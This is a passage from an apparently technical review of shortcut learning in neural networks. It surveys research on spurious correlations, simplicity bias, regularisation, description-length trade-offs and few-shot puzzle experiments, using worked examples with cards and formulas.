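The irrelevant inputs in the linear example match the labels only by chance. When an irrelevant feature correlates systematically with the label, a network can use that feature for most of its examples and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training data were men. The researchers measured the worst-group error, the error rate on the combination of hair colour and gender that a network classified least accurately.

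They trained networks of increasing width and adjusted the loss so that all four groups counted equally. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test images. As the networks grew, their average error fell, but the worst-group error rose to more than 60% for those large enough to fit every training image. These networks had the highest error on blond men, even though they had labelled every training image of blond men correctly. For waterbirds and landbirds, the worst-group error was similarly lower for the best small model (26.6%) than for the models that fitted every training image (at least 42.4%).

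Making the network larger did no harm when the researchers removed the spurious feature from artificial data, or when they made it agree with the label only half the time. They concluded that large networks tend towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Their simulation fits this account. The spurious feature disagreed with the label in 300 of the 3,000 training examples. The best rule based only on the noisy core features would get about 16% of the examples wrong, or nearly 480, so the rule based on the spurious feature leaves fewer exceptions to memorise.

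For a linear model, Sagawa and colleagues derived this tendency from the minimum-norm solution. Each memorised example adds to the sum of the squared weights, so a rule with fewer exceptions has a smaller total. The amount added is about 1 divided by the sum of the example's squared irrelevant inputs. In the linear example above, this is only 1/1,000, so the minimum-norm solution practically memorises all twenty examples. In the analysis by Sagawa and colleagues, the noise inputs are much smaller, so each memorised example adds much more, and the number of exceptions determines which feature the model uses.

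The account also explains why giving the rare groups more weight in the loss did not fix the large networks. If the linear model can fit every example, reweighting the examples does not change its final solution, but discarding some does. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's average error of 11.3% with all the data.

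This subsampling requires someone to know which feature is spurious. It is also harder with only a handful of examples. While 3.4% of CelebA is still several thousand photographs, balancing the eight cards by colour leaves only four: one red triangle, one blue triangle, one red non-triangle and one blue non-triangle. No choice of four such cards also balances size and position.

### Skewed data with a reliable core feature

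When core features are noisy, other information can help a network predict the labels. In the card example, however, shape predicts every label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why networks use spurious features even in such easy tasks. The simplest case has one core input and one spurious input, each +1 or −1. If the two inputs agree in some examples and disagree in others, the smallest set of weights that separates the classes has a weight of zero on the spurious input.

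Real images differ from this case because their core features vary from one example to the next. On datasets of digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples, perhaps because larger samples contain more unusual ones. A classifier that uses only core features needs weights large enough to separate the whole training set. If it uses the spurious feature for the majority, its core weights only have to separate the minority, so they can be much smaller. They call this difference in size a geometric skew. The stronger the spurious correlation, the smaller the minority and the smaller the core weights can be.

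They also identified a statistical skew, which comes from stopping training too early. Gradient descent gives weight to a spurious feature in its first steps, as it does with the cards, and takes extremely long to remove that weight under the usual classification losses. The ratio of spurious to core weight can fall as slowly as 1 divided by the logarithm of the training time. To isolate this effect, the researchers started with a balanced set of images and duplicated those in which the spurious feature agreed with the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which weights separate the classes, but the networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature.

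### When a penalty on squared weights adds to the problem

Ridge regularisation, a common way to limit overfitting, adds *λ* times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Like the minimum-norm solution, it can spread weight over irrelevant inputs, as the eight cards show. Suppose the loss is the average squared error. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for shape and 0 for the other properties. With *λ* = 1, they are 0.38 for shape and 0.15 for each of the others, and the network mislabels the ninth card as B. It mislabels that card whenever *λ* is above 0.5.

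Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this effect for large data sets. To measure how far a model relies on a spurious feature, they take an example, keep its spurious part and replace its core part with that of an unrelated example. For a photograph of a boat on blue water, this might mean keeping the water and replacing the boat with a truck. They then compute the covariance between the model's output for the altered example and the label of the original. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the water, and a positive value means that the water alone moves the output towards "boat".

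For linear regression without a penalty, they proved that this covariance is zero on average as long as the examples determine the weights uniquely, which takes at least as many examples as inputs. A ridge penalty makes it positive. For example, if one core input and one spurious input, both ±1, agree three times in four, the best weight on the spurious input given unlimited data is 0.5*λ*/((1 + *λ*)² − 0.25), which is zero without a penalty (*λ* = 0). With a penalty, moving some weight from the core input to the spurious one lowers the total loss, because two smaller weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

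In this example, the covariance peaks at about 0.07 when *λ* is near 0.87, and then falls towards zero. It falls because a heavy penalty shrinks all the weights, but the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising, from zero towards one half. A classifier that uses only the sign of the score depends on the relative sizes of the weights, and several spurious features together can outweigh the core feature, as they do on the ninth card.

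Researchers often choose *λ* by testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, for linear regression with enough examples per input and uncorrelated core inputs, the value with the lowest test error lies in the range where spurious reliance is positive and still increasing. Relying on blue water improves predictions when most boats in the test data are on blue water. Reliance also tends to be greater when the spurious feature varies in only a few dominant ways, as a plain background does. When Bombari and Mondelli processed the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to remove this regularity, the covariance fell.

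Networks with many more weights than examples relied on spurious features even without a penalty. To explain this, Bombari and Mondelli studied a network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the last layer. They proved that when this layer is very wide, the network makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if nobody adds one. The strength of this implicit penalty depends on the function that the hidden units apply. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05 for a common function, which made the network clearly rely on spurious features. For a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance almost disappeared.

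The linear example with a thousand coin tosses shows where such a penalty comes from. A network with only the relevant input and a ridge penalty of strength *λ* gives that input a weight of 1/(1 + *λ*). Setting *λ* = *d*/*n* gives *n*/(*n* + *d*), the weight derived at the start. A thousand irrelevant inputs therefore have the same effect on the relevant weight as a penalty of strength 50. They can fit each example's label separately, which leaves less for the relevant input to fit. The non-linear part of the hidden units has the same effect in the wide random network.

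The proof that regression without a penalty has no spurious reliance does not apply here, because it requires at least as many training examples as inputs, so that only one set of weights fits best. With 20 examples and 1,001 inputs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm solution is the one that ridge regression approaches as the strength of its penalty goes to zero.

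The covariance measure also misses reliance on chance correlations, which appears as ordinary test error. In the linear example, the measure is zero although the network is right on only 56% of new examples. The coin tosses add noise to the score but do not move it towards either label on average, and the measure detects only reliance on systematic correlations.

A small training set can have both problems at once. Suppose the linear example has one more input, which is systematically correlated with the label and agrees with it on 15 of the 20 examples. Under the implicit penalty of 50, this input gets about half as much weight as the relevant input, even though the relevant input alone predicts every label.

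## What "simplest" means to a person and to a network

"Triangles are A" is the shortest rule that fits the eight cards, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions, but the toy network does not start by learning this rule. It mislabels the ninth card after its first step, and with the logistic loss it never corrects the mistake.

Both premises can be true because "simple" means something different in each. A rule is simple in the first premise if a person can state it briefly. A function is simple in the second if it has some property that training favours, such as small weights or a direct dependence on the pixels. The argument works only if the rules rank in the same order under both meanings, and for the cards they don't.

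### Ranking the rules for the cards

The table compares three rules that label all eight cards correctly. The weights are for the toy network with one input per property, and they follow the wording of each rule. The first rule uses shape alone, the second weights colour, size and position equally, and the points system gives shape double weight. Each set of weights is scaled so that the lowest score on the correct side is 1.

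| Measure | Triangles are A | Two of red, large and left | Points system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties used | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Computable as one weighted sum of pixels | no | yes | no |

The intended rule takes the fewest words to state, uses the fewest inputs and has the smallest sum of absolute weights. The points system has a smaller sum of squared weights because it spreads the weight over four inputs. The smallest possible sum of squares is 0.75, which occurs when the weights are in the ratio 3:1:1:1. These weights give the ninth card a score of exactly zero.

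The last row of the table concerns a network that receives pictures. Suppose each card shows a bright red or blue figure on a black background, and the network receives a red value and a blue value for every pixel. Weights of +1 on all red values and −1 on all blue values give a positive total for a red figure. Weights of +1 on the left half of the picture and −1 on the right half give a positive total for a figure on the left. The sum of these two totals is clearly positive for a red figure on the left, clearly negative for a blue figure on the right, and zero for the other two combinations. If we add a small extra weight on every pixel and subtract a constant, the figure's size determines the sign in those two cases. A network can therefore compute the two-out-of-three rule without a hidden layer.

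A single weighted sum of the pixels cannot recognise triangles if the figures may appear anywhere in the picture. Across all positions, a triangle covers each pixel as often as a square of the same area does, except near the edges. Their average scores are therefore the same, so the sum cannot score every triangle higher than every square. A network needs hidden units that compare neighbouring pixels before it can use shape.

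A rule's description length depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with two kinds of rule, one bit selects the kind. A rule about one property takes three more bits to select one of the four properties and its direction, and a majority vote of three properties takes five more to select the three properties and their directions. "Triangles are A" therefore takes four bits, the two-out-of-three rule takes six, and a plain list of the eight labels takes eight. In a language for operations on pixels, the definition of a triangle is long, and the two-out-of-three rule has the shortest description.

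Any two general-purpose programming languages give description lengths that differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. That number is negligible for a data set with millions of labels, but eight binary labels contain only eight bits, so the choice of language can easily determine which rule is shortest.

Scimeca and colleagues use the number of weight settings that produce a function to link its description length to how likely training is to find it. Earlier theoretical work had shown that far more weight settings produce functions with short descriptions than functions with long ones. In their experiments, solutions based on the networks' preferred cues took up a much larger volume of weight space than other solutions, so a random start is more likely to lead to one of them. When they removed colour, the cue the networks used most, the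 networks switched to size. On photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks tended to use ethnicity most and age least.

### What people find simple

*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) cites several experiments in which people favoured rules with short logical descriptions. It also lists a human bias towards classifying objects by shape. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) reviews work in which people learned tasks built from simple abstract rules more easily than tasks with the same statistics but no such structure. "Triangles are A" therefore appeals to someone looking at the cards both because it is short and because it is about shape. The networks that Scimeca and colleagues tested instead favoured colour over shape.

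People and networks share some preference for simple rules. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), researchers taught people to sort eight stimuli into two classes. A rule about one feature was right for six stimuli and wrong for the other two, the exceptions. Training had five blocks of 48 trials, and in the standard condition 12 trials in each block showed exceptions. The researchers also trained one small network on each participant's sequence of stimuli, and found simplicity biases in both people and networks. This makes it less likely that the two differ only because networks usually see different data, but a shared preference for one-feature rules does not determine which feature a learner will choose when several are available.

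### Predictive features and available ones

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. For each example, they drew two hidden numbers, one core and one shortcut, and mixed them into an input of 100 numbers. The core number's sign matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut number's sign matched it at most that often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input, by 64 in some tests.

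Some use of the shortcut number is reasonable, because two imperfect clues can be better than one. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted only the excess reliance as bias. When both numbers were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut number even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in networks without non-linear units.

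The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each figure stood for one of the two numbers. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too much on the larger figure, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, networks were more sensitive to the background than its value as a predictor justified. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds shown outside their usual habitat.

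Colour can affect how a network labels a card, even though shape is the better predictor, because colour is more available. A red or blue figure changes the colour total of the whole picture, whereas a triangle and a circle differ in a few pixels along the outline.

However, these experiments were not few-shot. In the tests with 100 inputs, Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 training examples, enough to determine a linear network's weights. When there are fewer examples than inputs, availability matters in linear networks too, which is why enlarging the relevant input helped so much in the earlier example.

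### Why easy features come first

Hermann and colleagues also derived the availability bias mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output for another. They studied a very wide network with one hidden layer, in which the kernel hardly changes during training. They assumed that each class forms a tight cluster and replaced the kernel for non-linear units with a simpler approximation. Under these assumptions, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and distance between the classes. Strong amplification can therefore compensate for weak predictivity, though a linear network has no such bias.

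The kernel also determines the order of learning. The network's output splits into independent patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions, each with its own eigenvalue. With a squared loss, the error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−*ηκt*), where *η* is the learning rate, *κ* the eigenvalue and *t* the training time, so the network learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue in a tenth of the time.

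Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts can correspond to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They assumed a linear network, data in round clusters, and so many examples that the sample is practically a continuous distribution. They also assumed that most examples are in clusters where the shortcut holds. A direction shared by many examples then has a large eigenvalue, so the network learns it early.

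Longer training does not remove the advantage. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of each cluster has size

*πm*/(*v* + *πm*²),

where *π* is the cluster's share of the examples, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* is the average variance within clusters. With *m* = 1 and *v* = 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With *v* = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The larger cluster dominates only if examples within a cluster differ considerably. This is why Lim and colleagues find a bias in linear networks while Hermann and colleagues, who assumed tight clusters, do not.

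Lim and colleagues then tested a pre-trained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds and celebrities. The labels implied by a shortcut matched the leading eigenfunctions more closely than the true labels did. They had chosen these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test answers, so the result is consistent with their account but does not test whether the account can predict the network's behaviour.

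*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a second proof, for networks that change their features during training. The network receives *d* inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the XOR rule, and neither of those two inputs predicts the label on its own. The third input is a shortcut that nearly always equals the label, and the rest are random.

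LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that gradient descent learns the shortcut first. Early in training, the shortcut and XOR parts of the network both grow exponentially, but the shortcut part has a head start of about a factor of √*d*. Once the shortcut gives most examples high scores for the correct label, their losses are so small that they barely change the weights, and the XOR part stays small. In the limit of many inputs, the network labels every example correctly if the shortcut holds and wrongly if it doesn't. This remains true even after training on as many examples as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

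The proof assumes one hidden layer, new examples at every step, and a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. With a larger, fixed share of exceptions, some hidden units in the researchers' simulations started to learn XOR after about 500 steps of 5,000 new examples each, or about 2.5 million examples, while others kept the shortcut. The result applies to the cards only by analogy. Shape is the easy linear feature if the network receives one input per property, but the feature that needs hidden units if it receives pixels.

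Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, offer a theory of when a network abandons a shortcut. They assume that training first reaches an exact fit based on the shortcut, that every such fit has larger weights than some fit based on the intended features, and that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually moves the network from one to the other. The delay is then proportional to

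(1/*ηλ*) × log(*V*₁/*V*₂),

where *λ* is the strength of the weight decay and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the sums of squared weights for the shortcut and the intended solution. With *η* = 0.001, *λ* = 0.1 and a ratio of 10, the formula gives about 23,000 steps.

The evidence for this theory is weak. Truong and Truong put coloured borders on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Accuracy on pictures without borders fell from 78% when the border colour matched the kind of object half the time to 10%, which is chance, when it always matched. Most theories of shortcuts would predict this drop. The delay did not change with *λ* as the formula requires, and in the bird photographs, accuracy on the worst group stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength of weight decay. Truong and Truong also contradict themselves about whether shortcuts have larger or smaller weights. On the eight cards, the key assumption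 fails for the points system, which has a smaller sum of squared weights than shape alone.

### Paying for a rule in bits

None of these theories predicts how many examples a network needs before the intended rule becomes the better choice. Marty and colleagues address this with the two-part code mentioned earlier. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of *N* examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a rule *p*, which takes *L*(*p*) bits, and then the information needed to recover the labels from the rule's predictions. If the rule gives a label probability *q*, that label takes −log₂ *q* bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits and a 50% guess takes one bit.

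Some of that cost is the same for every rule, because the labels may be partly random. Leaving it out, the expected cost is

*L*(*p*) + *N* × KL(*p*).

Here KL(*p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per label from using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. A learner that minimises the total chooses a rule that is 100 bits longer only if it saves more than 100/*N* bits per label.

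Three ways of encoding binary labels illustrate the trade-off. The first treats every label as a coin flip, so it uses 0 bits for a rule and 1 bit per label. The second uses a shortcut that takes 50 bits to describe and needs another half a bit per label, which corresponds to a rule that is right 89% of the time. The third uses the intended rule, which takes 300 bits to describe and makes no errors.

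| Examples | Coin flips | Shortcut | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 55 bits | 300 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 100 bits | 300 bits |
| 300 | 300 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
| 500 | 500 bits | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 550 bits | 300 bits |

The best choice changes from coin flips to the shortcut at 100 examples, and from the shortcut to the intended rule at 500. Without the shortcut, the intended rule would be the best choice from 300 examples, so the shortcut delays it by 200 examples.

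Ten binary labels take ten bits to list, so a rule shortens the total description only if the rule itself takes fewer than ten bits. The four-bit version of "triangles are A" shortens the total for the eight cards, but only because the language already contained the word "triangle". If a network needs hundreds of bits to build the concept from pixels, memorising the labels takes fewer. Marty and colleagues accept this and describe memorisation as the rational solution when data are that scarce.

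More data are not always better in this theory. The lower limit for robust learning is the number of examples at which the intended rule becomes preferable to a simple shortcut. There can also be an upper limit, beyond which the preferable rule is an even longer one that exploits complicated peculiarities of the training data. Between these limits, the preference for short rules protects the network from complicated shortcuts. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no amount of data of the same kind makes the intended rule the best choice.

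### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested both limits by training networks to tell pictures of handwritten digits below five from the rest. For the lower limit, they coloured the digits red or green so that colour indicated the correct label 75% of the time, while shape always did. A predictor that uses only colour needs about 0.81 bits per label, just 0.19 fewer than guessing. The theory nevertheless predicts that colour will dominate in small training sets, because the colour rule takes far fewer bits to describe than the shapes of ten handwritten digits. In the experiment, networks relied on colour when trained on small sets and on shape when trained on larger ones.

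For the upper limit, they reversed the label of 15% of the pictures, so that a rule based on the digit could be right at most 85% of the time and needed about 0.61 bits per label. Colour alone was now useless, because red meant "five or more" in half of the pictures and "below five" in the other half. A pattern of black and white pixels along the right edge showed which meaning applied. There were 50 patterns for each meaning, and a network that had memorised all 100 could combine pattern and colour to predict every label. As the training set grew, the networks relied more on the digit at first, then less as they learned the patterns.

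To compare theory and experiment, the researchers measured *L*(*p*) by training a network on data in which only one feature was informative, measuring its error on the next examples, adding those to the training set, and repeating the process. The description length in bits is the total error in excess of the final level. Across many versions of the task, with different noise levels and numbers of patterns, the training-set size at which the theory predicted a switch of features had a correlation of 0.976 with the size at which networks actually switched.

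This is good evidence that the trade-off describes small, fully connected networks on this kind of task. But the measurement gives "simple" yet another meaning. Here, a rule has a short description if a network of the same design can learn it from few examples, however many words a person would need to state it. The agreement shows that how quickly a network learns each feature on its own predicts which feature it will use when they are available together, but it does not connect the network's kind of simplicity with the card-maker's.

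The theory also simplifies the competition by assuming that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features. It therefore predicts a sudden switch between rules, but the networks switched gradually and used both features near the switch. The points system for the cards mixes features in this way. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps because a pre-trained network already contains part of the description of the intended rule, so less remains to be added when training on labelled examples begins.

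### When one example carries hundreds of bits

The counts so far assume that each label carries one bit, but in some abstract-reasoning puzzles the answer is a whole picture. A 10 × 10 grid in ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so it carries up to 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. An intended rule that takes 300 bits to describe and predicts such a grid exactly can therefore be shorter than the answer to a single example. With binary labels, the same rule is shorter than the list of answers only when there are more than 300 examples.

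The real saving is usually smaller because a simple rule may already predict most of the grid. Suppose the correct output equals the input except in ten cells. Correcting the rule "copy the input" then takes about 76 bits per example: 44 to say which cells change and 32 to give their new colours. At four examples, the 300-bit rule becomes shorter than copying with corrections. A puzzle with a handful of examples can still reach that number, but "copy the input" is the shortcut to watch for.

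A rich output also makes accidental matches very unlikely. An unrelated rule has an even chance of getting a binary label right, but practically no chance of reproducing a grid of a hundred cells. Six examples with grids therefore provide much more evidence than six with binary labels, although researchers call both few-shot. The bit count describes only the best case, in which the learner finds the shortest total description, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it.

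### Does a theorem favour simple rules?

Even if a learner always found the shortest description, we would still need a reason to expect it to do well on new examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues object, as mentioned in the first section, that classical learning theory provides such a reason for small classes of rules but not for individual simple rules.

The difference is easiest to see with a finite class of rules. Suppose someone fixes *M* rules before drawing *n* random examples. A rule with an error rate above *ε* fits all the examples with probability at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one such rule fits them all is at most *M*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The cards have four properties, so there are eight rules that use one property in one direction. If one of them fits 20 random cards, its error rate is below about 22% with 95% confidence. For the class of all 65,536 rules for the sixteen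 kinds of card, the bound is 51%, which doesn't guarantee that the rule is better than guessing.

The calculation would give the same guarantee for any eight rules, even if each took a page to write down. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that classes of simple rules tend to be small because there are few short descriptions, but that the guarantee comes from the class being small, not from the rules being simple. Counting adjustable numbers can also be misleading. The curves *y* = sin(*αx*) have only one, *α*, yet the family is so flexible that the classical guarantees don't apply to it.

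An over-parametrised network can fit random labels, so its class of functions is far too large for these guarantees. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that anyone who explains the network's success by a preference for "simple" functions is presenting a substantive assumption about which functions are good as an established principle.

The best reply is that there are theorems about individual rules. Fix a language before seeing the data, in which no rule's description is the beginning of another's, and share out the permitted risk *δ* so that a rule of *L* bits gets the fraction 2⁻ᴸ. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every rule that fits all *n* examples then has an error rate of at most

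1 − (*δ* × 2⁻ᴸ)^(1/*n*).

With 20 examples and 95% confidence, this limit is 25% for a four-bit rule. A 300-bit rule needs 305 examples before the limit falls below 50%. Shorter rules have better guarantees, which seems to be what is missing according to the objection. More refined bounds of this kind give meaningful results for large networks.

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of these refined bounds but are not satisfied. Such a bound holds for every language, including one in which "triangles are A" takes 300 bits and the two-out-of-three rule takes four. It gives a useful guarantee only if some rule that fits the data is short in the chosen language. Whether that happens depends on the task, so relying on the guarantee means assuming something about the world when choosing the language.

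For the eight cards, ordinary language is a reasonable choice because people who label cards tend to use short rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider local explanations of this kind, in which a preference for simplicity succeeds because of how people produce a particular sort of data. This reasoning supports a learner that ranks rules by their length in words. A network trained from random weights on pixels ranks rules differently, and the card-maker's habits are no reason to trust its ranking.

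Researchers can try to give a network the human ranking of which rules are simplest. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* describes a network trained on many artificial concepts, sampled so that rules with short logical descriptions came up more often. The paper suggests that sampling shape-based concepts more often could add a shape bias. The network's preference for short rules comes from these earlier tasks, and someone has to choose the language used to generate the tasks.

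## Networks trained from scratch on a single puzzle

Researchers can see what gradient descent does without the help of earlier tasks by training a network from random weights on a single puzzle. Barak and Loewenstein's experiments come closest to this, because each network trains on only five images before answering.

### Five images and four options

Each image shows between one and nine identical grey objects on a 3 × 3 grid. The images can differ in the number of objects and in their shade of grey (which the researchers call colour), size, shape and arrangement. In each puzzle, one of these properties changes in a regular pattern over five images. For example, the objects may grow a little each time. The other four properties either stay constant or vary at random as distractors. The network has to pick the sixth image from four options, only one of which continues the pattern, so random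 guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

The puzzle has no labels, so the network can learn only from the order of the images. One part of the network, the encoder *Z*, turns each image into a single number, and the other compares the numbers for consecutive images. If the encoder's output tracked only size, a puzzle about growing objects would become a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the next number would be obvious.

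An encoder can also make the next number predictable by giving every image the same number, but then the numbers are useless for choosing an answer. In *Naïve Artificial Intelligence*, Barak, Avidan and Loewenstein (2020) discuss this problem in an early version of the experiment. They added a penalty for consecutive outputs that are too close together, and trained each network for 200 steps.

### One training step

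In 2022, Barak and Loewenstein cut the training to a single step. Their best model uses a predictor, *T*, which takes the output for one image and predicts the output for the next. The prediction error between images *i* and *j* is

*ε*(*i*, *j*) = (*T*(*Z*(*xᵢ*)) − *Z*(*xⱼ*))².

For each of the first four images, the model computes the fraction

e^(−*ε*(*i*, *i*+1)) / [e^(−*ε*(*i*, 1)) + … + e^(−*ε*(*i*, 5))].

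This fraction is close to 1 when the prediction is near the output for the next image and far from the outputs for the other images. The loss is minus the average logarithm of the four fractions. An encoder that gives every image the same number makes each fraction 1/5, for a loss of about 1.6, so this useless solution no longer gives a low loss. After one step, the network picks the option that fits best as the sixth image.

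| Property that follows the rule | No distractors | Four distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 97% | 42% |
| Colour | 96% | 55% |
| Number | 60% | 40% |
| Shape | 71% | 26% |

Untrained networks did not solve the puzzles, so the high scores come from what the network learned from the five images. But the puzzles without distractors do not test whether a network can ignore irrelevant features, because only one property varies in them. With four distractors, accuracy is much lower, and for shape it is practically at chance.

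The shape rule differs from the others because the shape alternates between triangle and square. The network scored 71% on this rule, but it may not have learned the alternation, because picking at random among the options whose shapes have already appeared does nearly as well. The correct option always shows a shape that has appeared, while the wrong options draw from the other four shapes, only one of which has appeared. If the three wrong options all show different shapes, this method is right 62.5% of the time.

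The success also depends on assumptions the researchers built into the model. Their predictor computes a change and adds it to the current output. When they replaced it with one that computes the next output directly, average accuracy over all puzzles fell from 52% to 29%. A relation network, which learns any relation between pairs of images instead of predicting one from the other, averaged 42%.

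Deeper encoders did no better than the small convolutional one. VGG11, a standard image network, came closest with 45%, and ResNet-18 reached 29%. Barak and Loewenstein suggest that more complex networks need more data.

After the small network had trained on 1,000 puzzles, its accuracy on size and colour could rise above 90%, even with four distractors. Five images are therefore enough for a network that already has suitable weights, but one training step from random weights usually does not produce them. Training on one rule typically lowered accuracy on the others, and training on shape lowered accuracy even on shape itself.

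### Ten steps and a simpler loss

For their 2024 experiments, Barak and Loewenstein replaced the predictor with a single adjustable number, *θ*. The relation module, which compares two consecutive images, computes

*R* = (*Z*(*xᵢ*) − *Z*(*xᵢ*₊₁) + *θ*)².

The loss is the average of *R* over the four consecutive pairs. It is zero if the encoder's output changes by exactly *θ* from each image to the next. After ten training steps, the network compares the fifth image with each option and picks the option with the smallest *R*.

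The encoder has three convolutional layers with small filters, followed by five fully connected layers that reduce the results to one number. Accuracy averaged 58% over puzzles about colour, number and size with every combination of distractors. The researchers then kept parts of the network at their random starting values to find out which parts needed training.

| Parts left at random values | Average accuracy |
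|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| *θ* | 58% |
| Convolutional layers | 57% |
| Convolutional layers and *θ* | 58% |
| Fully connected layers | 34% |
| Whole encoder | 30% |

Only the fully connected layers need training. The convolutional layers are useful even with random filters, since removing them lowered accuracy to 48%. Random filters respond to brightness and edges, so some of their outputs vary with the shade, size or number of the objects. Training the fully connected layers changes how much each of these outputs contributes to the final number.

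### What the training amplifies

A simplified calculation shows which filter outputs gain influence. Suppose the encoder's final number is a weighted sum of filter outputs, and that it starts out almost the same for all five images compared with *θ*. Each middle image appears in two pairs, which pull its number in opposite directions and cancel. Only the first and last images are left. If *θ* is positive, gradient descent lowers the number for the first image and raises it for the fifth. The weight on each filter output therefore changes in proportion to

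*θ* × (its value for image 5 − its value for image 1).

This resembles the first step on the eight cards, where each property gained weight according to how well it matched the labels. Here the match is with the order of the images. Barak and Loewenstein used a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step, but the rescaling does not change the direction in which each weight moves at first.

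Barak and Loewenstein's measurements fit this account. In one network, the size of the slopes for a filter output had a correlation of 0.97 with how strongly that output varied with image order, and the relation was similar across puzzles. During training, the encoder's final number became more correlated with both the relevant property and irrelevant ones, although they had expected its correlation with irrelevant properties to fall. They conclude that training amplifies any feature that varies with the order of the images, whether or not it is relevant.

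They also compared six kinds of puzzle with a single distractor. Accuracy tended to be higher where the final number followed the relevant property much more closely than it followed the distractor. The trend was statistically significant, although it was based on only six data points.

Distractors often change at least as much as the relevant property. Colour and size each have six levels, so a property that rises steadily over six images must go up one level at a time, and it rises four levels between the first image and the fifth. A six-level distractor that takes a random value in each image changes by at least four levels between the same two images in one puzzle out of six. In those puzzles, the size of the change gives no reason to favour the relevant property.

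### Chance trends in five images

All five images contribute to a feature's correlation with image order, and chance correlations are common in so short a sequence. Suppose a feature takes independent, normally distributed (Gaussian) values in the five images. Subtracting the average leaves four independent directions in which the values can vary. The correlation *r* with the order is then the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one in four-dimensional space. Its probability density is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), a half-ellipse that is highest at zero but still broad at large values. The chance that *r* is at least *c* in size is

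1 − (2/*π*) × (*c*√(1 − *c*²) + arcsin *c*).

The chance that a single feature reaches *c* is 39% for *c* = 0.5 and 10% for *c* = 0.8. With four such features, the chance that at least one reaches 0.5 is 86%. The relevant property rises steadily, so its correlation is 1, but a weak trend in a feature that the filters respond to strongly can outweigh a perfect trend in one that they barely respond to.

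Longer sequences would reduce the problem. The chance of a correlation of at least 0.5 falls to 14% with ten images and 2.5% with twenty. Requiring the feature to rise or fall at every step would also help, since a continuous random feature does so in only 2 of the 120 possible orderings of five values, or 1.7%. The loss could in principle distinguish a steady rise from an uneven one, because it is zero only for equal steps. But ten small training steps from random weights take the network only part of the way to zero loss.

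### When a learner cannot tell YY from YZ

Some rules depend only on how things relate to one another, such as whether two letters are the same, rather than on properties of a single image, such as size or colour. Someone who learns that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words while AG, LM, GL and MA are bad will probably say that YY is good and YZ is bad. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) proves that many learning methods cannot make this inference, developing an argument from *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016).

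Let *L*(*D*, *w*) be the score that a learner gives to the word *w* after training on the data *D*. Let *τ* be a transformation that swaps Y and Z whenever either is the second letter of a word, so it turns YY into YZ. The theorem needs two conditions:

- The transformation leaves the training data unchanged, so *τ*(*D*) = *D*. This holds here because no training word contains Y or Z.
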